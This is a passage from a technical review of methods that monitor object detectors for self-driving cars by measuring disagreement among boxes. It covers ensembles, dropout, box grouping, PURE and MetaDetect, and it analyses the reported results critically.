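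A second test did use disagreement between the heads, this time to detect whether an image came from KITTI or from another dataset. The ensemble's score again had to be used instead. The table gives the AUROC for each system, with an added column for the ensemble's ranking reversed.

| Other dataset | Ensemble of five, score | Same ranking reversed | Two heads, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons (street scenes) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
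| BDD | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| COCO | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

An AUROC of 0.10 is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the test treated a high score as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Reversing the ranking turns 0.10 into 0.90 and removes most of the two heads' advantage on BDD and COCO. The test also doesn't show whether the five networks' disagreement would have been a better or worse signal than the two heads' disagreement.

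It is also debatable whether BDD images should raise an alarm at all, since a detector trained on KITTI ought to cope with road scenes from another camera. In *Situation Monitor*, Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) count alarms on another driving dataset as mistakes and criticise the earlier architecture for raising them.

### Different designs or different sensors

Two detectors with different architectures differ from each other more than two copies of one network do, but they may still share a camera, training images and labelling mistakes. A second sensor removes the dependence on one camera. If the camera is misaligned, a LiDAR detector's boxes stay in place and make the shift visible. LiDAR also supplies its own light, so darkness affects it less than it affects a camera.

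Comparing two detectors requires a full run of each. If the car already runs both for other reasons, the comparison adds little computation, and neither detector has to be retrained. The software still has to convert the boxes to the same coordinates and the same point in time, because a car approaching at 50 km/h gets 0.7 metres closer between recordings taken 50 milliseconds apart.

Different sensors also disagree when nothing is broken. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, an alarm that went off whenever only one detector found an object would have gone off for almost a third of the objects.

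### Detectors that need no NMS

Grouping candidates works only if the detector gives several credible boxes per object. DETR and its successors, which are transformer detectors trained with one-to-one matching, output a fixed set of several hundred predictions, and training penalises every unmatched prediction that scores above zero.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) examined the unmatched predictions of four such detectors. The scores had fallen almost to zero, but many of the boxes still fitted real objects well. Training therefore lowers the duplicates' scores but leaves their boxes in place. A monitor that first drops low-scoring boxes loses nearly all the duplicates, and one that keeps every box has to separate the useful duplicates from hundreds of background predictions.

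Park and colleagues explain the good boxes as a hedge. During training, the network cannot be sure which prediction the matching will pick, and a random box would be costly if the matching picked it. The same uncertainty affects the scores. For an object whose class is clear, they derive the best score for a prediction that has probability P of being the match:

score = P / (P + 0.1 × (1 − P))

The factor 0.1 is a typical weight for errors on background. If one prediction is certain to be the match, its score should be 1 and all other scores should be 0. If two predictions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being the match, their scores become 0.99 and 0.53. Raised scores among the duplicates therefore indicate uncertainty.

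The paper turns this into a measure for a whole image by taking the average score of the predictions the system keeps and subtracting a multiple of the average score of those it discards. A multiple between 5 and 10 worked best. The next table compares how strongly this measure and the average score of the kept predictions alone correlated with the detector's real accuracy on each image. The ranges cover the four detectors, all trained on COCO.

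| Test images | Kept scores only | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.48–0.55 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.25–0.39 | 0.36–0.44 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 0.19–0.28 | 0.28–0.35 |

The contrast helped everywhere, but it was weakest in fog, where it is most needed. When Park and colleagues used the labels to select the matched predictions, the correlation in fog rose to between 0.61 and 0.67. Much of the loss therefore comes from not knowing which predictions to keep. The contrast needs one run and no retraining, but it cannot identify which box is wrong, and it does not use the distances between the boxes.

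The boxes can also come from different layers of the same network. DETR refines its predictions over several layers, and Park and colleagues read out boxes and scores after each one. In their examples, the main prediction's score rose or stayed high across layers in reliable images and did not rise in unreliable ones.

Methods that create their own variation do not depend on duplicates. Qutub and colleagues put two heads on DINO, a successor of DETR, and added a penalty for similar class outputs. Disagreement between the two heads' boxes separated COCO photographs from KITTI images with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.92 without the penalty. The method is not meant to flag other driving datasets, and it mostly did not, but they did not measure how well the detector performed on those datasets. It may therefore have performed poorly there without being flagged.

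### A detector that nobody may change

A manufacturer that has tested a detector for safety may not be free to retrain it or to replace its boxes with an average. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method designed for this situation. The spread it uses comes from slightly altered copies of the network, not from candidate boxes.

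Before deployment, the method estimates how far each weight could plausibly lie from its trained value. It assumes a bell curve around the trained weights, narrow where a small change would sharply worsen the fit to the training data and wide where it would not. This is known as the Laplace approximation. For each frame, the software then takes these steps:

1. It runs the original detector and keeps its boxes.
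2. It draws ten random weight changes from the bell curve, scales each down to a ten-millionth, and runs the detector once with each.
3. It divides the resulting tiny shifts of every box by the same factor, to estimate how far the box would have moved under the full change.
4. It computes the variance of the ten estimates for each of the box's nine numbers, which describe position, size, heading and speed, and adds these variances up.

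The planner still receives the original boxes. Monte Carlo dropout instead estimates uncertainty for the average of its runs, which may differ from the box the planner uses.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, using the nuScenes driving dataset. It took 542 milliseconds per frame, which is fewer than two frames per second and about as long as ten dropout runs (525 milliseconds). An exact calculation of the same quantity took 10.6 seconds because it needs nine backward passes through the network for every box.

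The quality of the alarm is doubtful. With the average uncertainty as threshold, the method flagged 40% of inaccurate boxes, against 9% for dropout, and Zhang and colleagues present this as a clear gain. But they also report that 92% of unflagged boxes were accurate and that the method sorted only 62% of all boxes correctly. If c is the share of unflagged boxes and i the share of inaccurate ones, these figures mean that

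0.08c = 0.60i and 0.92c + 0.40i = 0.62

so c is about 0.64 and i about 0.08. It follows that the method also flagged about 36% of the accurate boxes. A detection rate of 40% at a false-alarm rate of 36% is barely better than flagging boxes at random. The same calculation gives dropout a false-alarm rate of about 6%, so it was hardly more selective.

The size of the weight changes may be part of the problem. The share of inaccurate boxes that the method flagged fell from 40% to 1% with a factor of one thousandth. Zhang and colleagues argue that the smaller factor, one ten-millionth, is more exact. But that is close to the precision of the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, so some of the measured spread could be rounding error.

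### Cost, retraining and blind spots

| Source of the boxes | Cost per frame | Retraining | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from one run | one run and a grouping step | none | errors in the shared features; little to read in detectors without NMS |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one run per sample, often ten | none if the network has dropout layers | errors that the training data taught the whole network |
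| Recoloured objects | one more run per altered image | none | objects without a first box; errors that do not depend on colour |
| Deep ensemble | one run per copy | every copy | gaps and mistakes in the shared training data |
| Two heads on one backbone | one run and a second head | yes, with added penalties | errors in the backbone; possibly misplaced boxes on real objects |
| Different designs or sensors | one run per detector | none if the detectors exist | objects that no detector finds; with one camera, faults in that camera |
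| Score contrast in DETR-type detectors | one run | none, but labelled images to set the threshold | which box in the image is wrong |
| Slightly altered weights | eleven runs | none, but a calculation on training data | errors that small changes to the weights do not affect |

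## Matching the boxes and computing a disagreement score

When several detectors, or several runs of one detector, process a frame, their output does not show which boxes belong to the same object. The monitor therefore groups the boxes by object, handles objects that only some detectors found, and computes a disagreement score for each group. If the alarm concerns the whole frame, the monitor then combines the group scores.

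An invented example shows how much each choice matters. Three detectors that share a camera each return a box for the same pedestrian. Box C reaches 20 pixels further right than A, perhaps because it includes a suitcase. (These boxes are unrelated to the A, B and C of the earlier car example.)

| Box | Left | Top | Right | Bottom | IoU with A | IoU with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 140 | 150 | 1 | 0.789 |
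| B | 104 | 52 | 144 | 152 | 0.789 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 160 | 150 | 0.667 | 0.645 |

### Grouping the boxes

The common grouping rule takes the boxes one by one, adding each to an existing group if its IoU with that group reaches a threshold and otherwise starting a new group. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to street scenes with a threshold of 0.7, starting with the highest-scoring box and requiring the same class. The table shows how different thresholds group the three boxes. The last column gives the mean of 1 − IoU over the pairs within a group.

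| IoU threshold | Groups | Disagreement within the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, B and C together | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | A with B; C alone | 0.21 for A and B; none for C |
| 0.95 | A, B and C each alone | none |

At a threshold of 0.65, the result depends on how the matching rule handles C, which overlaps enough with A but not with B. At 0.95, the software counts three separate objects and finds no disagreement about their positions. A strict threshold limits how much spread a group can have, so low spread can result from the rule itself.

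A loose threshold causes the opposite problem. Suppose two pedestrians walk side by side, each with a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one box sits 8 pixels to the right of the other. The IoU of the two boxes is 32/48, or 0.667, the same as that of A and C, so no threshold can keep A and C together and these two pedestrians apart. If the software merges the pedestrians' boxes, one pedestrian disappears and the other appears to have an uncertain position.

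Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, grouped boxes from repeated dropout runs of SSD, a widely used camera detector. With a matching threshold of 0.8, their software often merged different objects in cluttered scenes, while at 0.95 it split single objects into several groups. In one image, 42 runs produced 393 boxes, which the software sorted into 29 groups, although a single run had found only nine objects. They still preferred 0.95, because later processing can join two groups more easily than it can separate boxes that were wrongly merged. That reasoning works for a robot building a map over many frames, but a monitor that scores each frame immediately has to join each object's groups first, or it will miss the disagreement between them.

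Another way to avoid merging two pedestrians into one group is to allow each group only one box per detector or run. If every detector returns both pedestrians, the second box has to start its own group. But if one detector finds only the left pedestrian and another finds only the right, the software can still pair the two boxes.

The evidence on this rule is mixed. *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (Miller, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) compared four grouping methods on 20 dropout runs of SSD, using the minimum uncertainty error, on which guessing scores 50%. On photographs of familiar objects, the one-box rule reduced the error from 21.6% to 20.7%. Over all the test images, which included unknown objects and underwater scenes, the best method scored 17.5% without the rule and 18.2% with it. Yang and colleagues also got slightly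 worse results with the rule, because a second box for the same object formed its own group and became a false positive. To decide whether to use the rule, engineers can count how often their own detector produces such duplicates and how often neighbouring objects merge.

The 2018 comparison also tested methods without a fixed overlap threshold. One of them, the Hungarian method, assigns each run's boxes to existing groups to minimize the total mismatch. These methods can let a stray box into a group, and many well-placed detections ended up with a large variance. This did not happen with a threshold, although badly placed detections could still have a small variance.

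Requiring the same class label improved most of the methods, mainly by separating overlapping objects of different classes. But it also hides disagreement about class. If two detectors label an object "pedestrian" and a third labels it "cyclist", the third box goes into its own group, and the software records two objects, each supported by only some of the detectors. A monitor meant to detect class disagreement should group by overlap alone, or check afterwards for overlapping groups with different labels.

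### Boxes without a partner

If a fourth detector, D, returns no box for the pedestrian, a score computed only from A, B and C stays at 0.30. If only A returned a box, there would be no pairs to compare, and software might record zero disagreement about an object that three of the four detectors missed.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, avoid this by keeping two values for each object found by a LiDAR ensemble. One is the mean of 1 − IoU over all pairs of boxes. The other concerns existence and, as in the earlier microscopy example, counts a missing box as a score of 0:

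existence uncertainty = 1 − (sum of the scores) / (number of detectors)

If A, B and C have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth detector counts as 0, the existence uncertainty is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.40. But four detectors that all return a box with a score of 0.6 also produce 0.40, although they agree completely. The formula measures low average confidence, which can have causes other than disagreement. The variance of the scores distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.125 in the first and zero in the second.

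*AdROD* (2026) describes a defence against printed patches designed to hide objects from a detector. The defence uses this kind of variance without grouping boxes. It compares the networks' scores at each anchor, so even a very low score counts towards the variance. It then ranks the anchors in each frame by variance. Every frame has a top-ranked anchor, even when the networks hardly differ, so the rank alone cannot serve as an alarm.

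Some systems first discard groups that few detectors support. Patel and Jung form a detection only if at least three members of the ensemble contribute a box. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three voting rules for combining detectors. The affirmative rule keeps every group, the consensus rule keeps groups found by at least half the detectors, and the unanimous rule keeps only groups found by all of them. With two detectors, the consensus rule also keeps every group, because one detector is half. A monitor should compute existence disagreement before any stricter vote, because such a vote removes the most disputed objects.

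Discarding very small groups is partly justified because repeated runs also add boxes where there is nothing. *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (Heidecker, El-Khateeb et al., 2024) compared 10 and 100 dropout runs on nuImages. The additional runs reduced missed objects from 18,542 to 14,765 but increased predicted objects that matched no label from 63,025 to 76,434. In the 2017 dropout experiments, which used 42 runs, requiring at least three boxes per group slightly reduced the number of unknown objects mistaken for known ones at the same accuracy, but requiring ten could make the system worse than the ordinary detector.

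Yang and colleagues keep small groups but lower their scores. They multiply the highest score in a group by the share of detection sets that found the object. For the pedestrian, that gives 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675. On Cityscapes, this reduced the calibration error to 10.4%, from 13.4% with the highest score alone and 14.1% with the average score. However, they compute the share by counting boxes, and a group may contain two from the same set, so the extra box can be counted in place of a set that missed the object.

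None of these formulas account for whether the object was within the sensor's field of view. If a car has a forward camera and an all-round LiDAR, every vehicle behind it lacks a camera box. The software should count only detectors whose sensor covers the object's location.

### Scoring a group

The simplest measure of spread is the total variance, the sum of the variances of the four coordinates. For A, B and C, the variance is 3.6 for the left edge, 0.9 for the top, 74.7 for the right and 0.9 for the bottom, for a total of 80 square pixels. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues, 2023) divides by the number of boxes, as in the calculation above. *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (Lu, Ali and colleagues, 2024) divides by one less, which gives 120. With 20 boxes the two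 versions differ by about 5%, but with three or four boxes an alarm threshold set for one version won't work for the other.

Other measures express disagreement relative to the size of the boxes. Heidecker and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each edge by the size of the average box. They also compute the IoU of every box with the average box, which takes 20 comparisons for 20 boxes instead of the 190 needed to compare all pairs. The last column of the table shows each measure after doubling every coordinate.

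| Measure | Example | Coordinates doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 80 square pixels | 320 square pixels |
| Mean of 1 − IoU over all pairs | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean of 1 − IoU with the average box | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the right edge / average width | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of the left edge / average width | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edge measures have the advantage of showing where the boxes differ. Here the difference is almost entirely at the right edge, which matters if the car is going to pass on that side.

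Doubling the coordinates roughly represents the car halving its distance to the pedestrian. The detectors still disagree about the same suitcase, but the total variance has quadrupled. An alarm set at 100 square pixels would not go off with the pedestrian at 40 metres but would at 20. Total variance therefore gives more weight to large, near objects and almost none to distant ones.

IoU has the opposite bias when the pixel error is the same at every distance, as it might be if image resolution limited accuracy. A sideways shift of 4 pixels gives 1 − IoU = 0.10 for a box 80 pixels wide, 0.18 for a 40-pixel box and 0.57 for a 10-pixel box. With a single IoU threshold, distant objects would cause most of the alarms. An engineer can set separate thresholds for ranges of box size or distance, or convert the spread into metres if the distance is known. LiDAR boxes are already in metres, so their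 variance does not shrink with distance as it does for boxes measured in pixels.

The variances of camera and LiDAR boxes are not comparable because, as Lou and colleagues point out, a camera box consists of pixel coordinates, while a LiDAR box has a position, dimensions and a rotation angle. In dense fog, the average variance of false positives rose sharply for their camera detector and fell slightly for their LiDAR detector. Applying the same variance threshold to both detectors would mostly separate boxes by sensor.

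For disagreement about class, the usual score is the entropy of the average class probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

If the average probabilities are 0.7 for pedestrian and 0.3 for cyclist, the entropy H is 0.61 with natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two classes. Ten runs that all gave 0.7 and 0.3 would produce this average, but so would seven runs that gave pedestrian a probability of 1 and three that gave cyclist a probability of 1, and the runs disagree only in the second case. Lu and colleagues also use mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs from H. It is 0 in the first case and 0.61 in the second.

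Entropy is also low when a probability is close to 0. Lou and colleagues found that, in bad weather, their LiDAR detector's false positives had lower entropy on average than its correct boxes, because many had very low scores. A monitor that flagged high entropy would have tended to flag correct boxes instead of false positives. The researchers correct for this with a second value, which measures how far a box's score and entropy lie from those of correct boxes in a labelled set.

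### PURE: the area covered by the corners

Catak, Yue and Ali (2021), in *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*, propose a complete procedure called PURE, which goes from repeated runs to a number for the whole image:

1. The software runs a camera detector 20 times with dropout switched on and collects all the boxes.
2. It groups them by their centres with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points lying close together. The radius is 100 pixels, and a group needs at least three boxes.
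3. For each group, it takes all the predicted positions of one corner and computes the area of their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. It repeats this for the other three corners.
4. It averages the four areas to get the object's uncertainty.
5. It averages over all objects to get the image's uncertainty.

In the pedestrian example, the three top-right corners are at (140, 50), (144, 52) and (160, 50). They form a triangle with a base of 20 pixels, a height of 2 pixels and an area of 20 square pixels. The bottom-right corners give the same area. On the left, two of the three corners coincide at both the top and bottom, so each hull is a line with no area. The average is (20 + 20 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 10 square pixels. Doubling the coordinates raises the average to 40, so PURE has the same bias towards near objects as total variance.

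Because PURE uses area, it can also miss disagreement in a single direction. If B had the same top and bottom edges as A and C, all the hulls would be lines and the uncertainty would be 0, even though the right edges would still be up to 20 pixels apart. Two boxes always give 0, however far apart they are. Exact alignment is unlikely over 20 runs, but PURE will still give a low value to a car whose rear edge is uncertain while its roof and wheels are clear. The hull also depends on the outermost corners, so one stray box can enlarge it, and further runs can enlarge it but never shrink it.

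The grouping step is crude for street scenes. KITTI images are about 1,224 pixels wide and 370 high, and two pedestrians whose centres are 50 pixels apart would fall into one group. DBSCAN also links chains of points, so a row of parked cars can merge into one group. The hulls then span the gaps between objects, so the disagreement score partly measures how crowded the street is.

Catak and colleagues tested PURE with a YOLO detector and two versions of SSD, at nine dropout rates from 10% to 50%. They correlated PURE's uncertainty with the IoU between predicted and labelled boxes on three driving datasets and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs, most of which show a single car.

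| Dataset | Weakest correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | −0.13 | −0.44 |
| BDD | −0.15 | −0.68 |
| NEXET | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| Stanford Cars | −0.25 | −0.78 |

All 108 correlations were negative, so a larger area was associated with less accurate boxes. Catak and colleagues call all of them statistically significant, but two of their published p-values, both for YOLO, are slightly above the 0.05 limit they use. The strongest correlation came from Stanford Cars, where there is little to group. On KITTI, even the best configuration explains only about a fifth of the variation in IoU (0.44² ≈ 0.19).

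The test provides little information about missed objects, even though the three detectors found only 19% to 36% of the labelled objects in KITTI. The uncertainty grew with the dropout rate, especially above 30%, so an alarm threshold chosen at one rate does not apply at another.

### From object scores to a frame score

PURE averages disagreement scores over the objects in an image, and Lu and colleagues do the same for stickers on laptops. In traffic, an average can hide strong disagreement about a single important object. The table compares three ways to combine the scores for a frame with ten objects, where the detectors disagree strongly about a pedestrian (0.60) and hardly at all about nine cars (0.05 each). The last column uses scores weighted by 1 / distance.

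| Scene | Mean | Maximum | Weighted by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 10 m, cars at 50 m | 0.105 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Pedestrian at 50 m, cars at 10 m | 0.105 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The mean would be just as high if the detectors disagreed slightly about all ten objects. The mean suits conditions that affect the whole image, such as fog or a dirty lens. The maximum reacts to the pedestrian, but it also rises with the number of objects. If each correctly detected object's score has an independent 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, a frame with 30 such objects triggers a false alarm 45% of the time.

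Heidecker and colleagues saw this effect when they selected every training image with at least one object that their software flagged as misplaced or misclassified. Almost every image qualified, so after four rounds they had left out only about 10% of the training data. They suggest requiring two such objects, which would select fewer images, but a monitor with this rule would ignore a doubtful detection of a pedestrian if it were the only one in the image.

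Weighting by distance favours objects that the car will reach sooner, but distance is only a rough guide to danger. A parked car 5 metres to the side may matter less than a pedestrian 30 metres ahead who is about to cross. Nagao and Machida mention measures for evaluating detectors that consider more than distance. One by Ceccarelli and colleagues includes the possibility of a collision and the time until it would happen, and one by Volk and colleagues includes the likely severity of an accident. The same quantities could weight disagreement scores, but on the road they have to be calculated from the boxes that the monitor is checking. If one detector places a pedestrian at 10 metres and another at 50, using the smaller distance is the cautious choice.

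The best way to combine the scores also depends on what counts as a bad frame. Nagao and Machida criticise measures that count an image as one error however many objects in it are wrong. In their example, two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detect the person, one detects the bicycle and neither detects the dog. Counting by image records a failure for both detectors, although both are right about one of the three objects and at least one is right about two. The maximum is the better starting point for an engineer who wants to know whether anything in the frame is wrong, while the mean is closer to the share of objects that are wrong.

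Frames without boxes need a separate rule, because scoring them as zero disagreement would make a blinded camera look like perfect agreement. Patel and Jung face a similar problem when they average the share of wrong boxes over frames, because a frame with no accepted boxes counts as free of errors. A system that rejects nearly everything can then meet its error limit even if every box it accepts is wrong, so Patel and Jung also report how many correct boxes the system accepts. A monitor can similarly report the number of groups with each frame score, so that a sudden drop to zero groups on a busy road is visible.

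## Predicting errors from the boxes: methods and results

A single disagreement score uses only one property of a group of boxes. An engineer can instead measure many properties, such as how many candidates NMS deleted, how high they scored and how far apart they were. A small model can then be trained on labelled images to predict errors from these measurements. Researchers call this meta classification if the model estimates the probability that a box is correct, and meta regression if it estimates the box's IoU with the true box.

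### MetaDetect, step by step

MetaDetect, which Schubert and colleagues published in 2020, needs no change to the detector and no extra run. It works as follows:

1. The detector processes labelled images, and the software records which candidates each kept box displaced during NMS.
2. For each kept box, the software computes 46 statistics plus one per class.
3. It compares each kept box with the labels. An IoU of at least 0.5 counts as correct.
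4. A small model learns to predict the result of that comparison from the statistics.
5. On the road, the software computes the same statistics and the small model returns its estimate.

| Statistics | Number |
|---|---|
| Boxes in the group, including the kept one | 1 |
| Edges and score of the kept box | 5 |
| Class probabilities of the kept box | one per class |
| Area and perimeter of the kept box | 2 |
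| IoU with the highest-scoring deleted candidate | 1 |
| Minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the edges, score, area and perimeter within the group | 28 |
| The same four values for the IoU between the kept box and its deleted candidates | 4 |
| Area divided by the perimeter and by the group's four perimeter values | 5 |

Only eight of the 46, and the class probabilities, describe the kept box alone. The other 38 depend on the candidates. In the earlier car example, NMS kept A and deleted B, and it kept C without deleting anything. The small model would receive these values, among others:

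| | Box A | Box C |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the group | 2 | 1 |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.075 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the left edge | 5 pixels | 0 |
| IoU with the best deleted candidate | 0.82 | 0 |
| IoU with the true box (the value to predict) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Schubert and colleagues compared a linear model, a small neural network and gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Gradient boosting worked best with the full set of statistics.

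### Results against the score

The baseline was a small model that received only the detector's score. Schubert and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on about 5,500 KITTI images and used 2,000 others for MetaDetect. They also used 4,952 images from Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs, and 2,500 from COCO. In each of ten repetitions, they fitted the small model on half the data and tested it on the other half. The table gives the results for boxes scoring at least 0.1. R² is the share of the variation in IoU that the model explains.

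| Detector | Dataset | AUROC, score | AUROC, MetaDetect | R², score | R², MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | KITTI | 0.960 | 0.972 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| YOLOv3 | Pascal VOC | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 0.913 | 0.951 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 0.931 | 0.940 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

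MetaDetect predicted errors better than the detector's own score in every comparison, usually by 0.01 or 0.02 AUROC. With YOLOv3, the gain was larger among boxes scoring at least 0.5, which a planner is most likely to use. For these boxes, AUROC rose from 0.918 to 0.964 on KITTI and from 0.806 to 0.898 on COCO. On KITTI, this means that when a correct box was paired with a wrong one, the correct box was rated as more likely to be wrong in 3.7% of pairs, down from 8.2%.

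The Faster R-CNN results on KITTI deserve less weight. Schubert and colleagues evaluated a pre-trained network on all the labelled KITTI images and note that it may have overfitted the training data. The highest AUROC in their paper, 0.9993, comes from this network with a score threshold of 10⁻¹². The score alone reached 0.9982 there, because such a low threshold admits a huge number of obviously wrong boxes.

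The meta regression baseline was also weaker than it could have been. For YOLOv3 on KITTI at a threshold of 0.5, gradient boosting on the score alone reached an R² of 0.397, but a linear model on the same score reached 0.419. MetaDetect reached 0.449, which is 5 percentage points above the gradient boosting baseline but only 3 above the linear model.

These results are from 2020 and the method needs a detector with NMS, but it is still used for such detectors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) applies MetaDetect to two other detectors, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, to find labelling mistakes. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) adapts MetaDetect's statistics to candidates before NMS, which changes which boxes can reach the final list. In the car example, NMS deletes B, the best-placed box, and a model that rates only the remaining boxes cannot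 recover it. A model that ranked B above A before NMS would make NMS keep B and delete the other two.

### More spread can mean a better box

One would expect widely scattered candidates to indicate a poor box. Schubert and colleagues list the statistics that correlated most strongly with IoU for YOLOv3 on KITTI, with every candidate scoring at least 0.01 included:

| Statistic | Correlation with IoU |
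|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the candidates' scores | 0.84 |
| Score of the kept box | 0.82 |
| Number of boxes in the group | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation of the IoU with deleted candidates | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation of a horizontal coordinate | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of the lower edge | 0.40 |

If these values are signed, greater spread was associated with better boxes. Schubert and colleagues do not state whether the values are signed or absolute, so this needs checking.

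For the scores, the positive sign follows almost directly from how NMS works. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, so all scores in a group lie between the threshold t and the kept box's score s. The standard deviation of numbers in a range cannot exceed half the range, so

standard deviation of the scores ≤ (s − t) / 2

With t = 0.01, a box that scores 0.05 can have a spread of at most 0.02, while a box that scores 0.95 can have a spread of up to 0.47. Only high-scoring boxes, which are usually correct, can have a large spread.

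The sign is less certain for the coordinates, but there are two reasons to expect it to be positive. First, real objects produce many candidate boxes, whereas a false positive on a shadow may have only one, and a single box has zero spread. Second, large boxes can have more spread, and they often show nearby objects that are easy to detect. NMS at a threshold of 0.5 can group boxes 100 pixels wide that are up to 33 pixels apart, but it can group boxes 20 pixels wide only if they are within 7 pixels of each other.

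An invented example shows what this does to an alarm. Suppose a detector returns 300 boxes:

| Group | Spread of the left edge | Boxes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other candidates | 0 pixels | 100 | 20 |
| Several candidates, close together | 3 pixels | 100 | 95 |
| Several candidates, scattered | 8 pixels | 100 | 75 |

An alarm for any spread above 5 pixels flags 25 of the 110 wrong boxes (23%) and 75 of the 190 correct ones (39%), so it does worse than flagging boxes at random. Flagging small spreads instead would catch the lone boxes but rate the scattered groups as safest. In this example, though, boxes with several candidates are more likely to be wrong when those candidates are scattered.

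A decision tree can handle this by checking the number of candidates first and the spread second. An engineer using a simple formula can partly handle it by treating lone boxes separately, comparing only groups of similar size, and dividing the spread by the width of the box. PURE, which ignores groups of fewer than three boxes, found the expected link between spread and error. Greater spread can therefore indicate lower reliability across repeated runs but fail to do so among the raw candidates of one run.

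### LiDAR boxes, and how much the candidates add

MetaDetect's comparison with the score does not show where the gain comes from. The small model also used the position, size and class of each box, which do not measure disagreement. A low score might be normal for a distant pedestrian but suspicious for a nearby lorry, and a model given the class and size can learn this without using any candidates.

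Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023), in *LMD*, extended the method to LiDAR and added the missing baseline. Their method, LidarMetaDetect, computes 90 statistics per box, including the candidate statistics, the number of laser points inside the box and how strongly the surfaces there reflected the laser. They used two detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and three datasets, one of them recorded by the car supplier Aptiv. They fitted the small models on validation data and tested them on separate data, which for nuScenes came from different scenes. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the label, seen from above, was at least 0.5. The table gives the AUROC.

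| Dataset | Detector | Score only | Kept box only | All 90 statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | PointPillars | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| KITTI | CenterPoint | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.947 |
| nuScenes | PointPillars | 0.813 | 0.900 | 0.928 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 0.862 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| Aptiv | PointPillars | 0.856 | 0.927 | 0.940 |
| Aptiv | CenterPoint | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.928 |

The middle column uses only the kept box's position, size, heading, class and score. On nuScenes and Aptiv, those values alone account for most of the improvement, including about 90% of it for CenterPoint on nuScenes. Everything else, including the laser points, reflections and candidates, added between 0.006 and 0.028, so disagreement probably contributes even less. Its contribution is consistent across all six combinations, but an engineer should first try the simpler version that uses only the kept box's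 values.

The small model works nearly as well with only a few inputs. For CenterPoint on nuScenes, five well-chosen statistics gave an AUROC within 0.002 of that from the full set, and ten came within 0.001.

The correlations listed for LiDAR are also all positive, and the same doubt applies to the sign of the correlation for spread. On nuScenes, the correlation between the number of candidates and IoU was 0.66 for PointPillars but only 0.30 for CenterPoint, so an engineer cannot transfer a rule about candidate counts from one detector to another.

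Accuracy can be misleading here because most low-scoring boxes are wrong. For CenterPoint on nuScenes, the small model classified 93% of 164,234 boxes correctly, but 81% of the boxes were false positives, so classifying every box as a false positive would have been 81% accurate. The small model identified 97% of the false positives but also rejected 22% of the correct boxes.

Label errors distort all of these figures. Riedlinger and colleagues reviewed boxes that counted as false positives but for which the small model predicted a high IoU. Of the top 100 on nuScenes, 43 were label errors, compared with 6 when they ranked the boxes by score and 3 when they drew them at random. On KITTI, even random draws of 100 apparent false positives found 20 label errors for PointPillars and 27 for CenterPoint. At that rate, a sizeable share of the apparent errors that a small model trains on are correct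 detections.

### What gradients and dropout add

In 2021, Riedlinger and colleagues tested whether information from inside the network improves on statistics of its output. During training, a network's boxes are compared with the labels to compute a gradient, which gives how much and in which direction each weight should change. There are no labels on the road, so the method temporarily treats the kept box as the label and compares the candidates for that object with it. If they match, the weights need little change and the gradient is small. The gradient therefore also measures disagreement among the candidates, but scales it by how much the network's weights would have to change.

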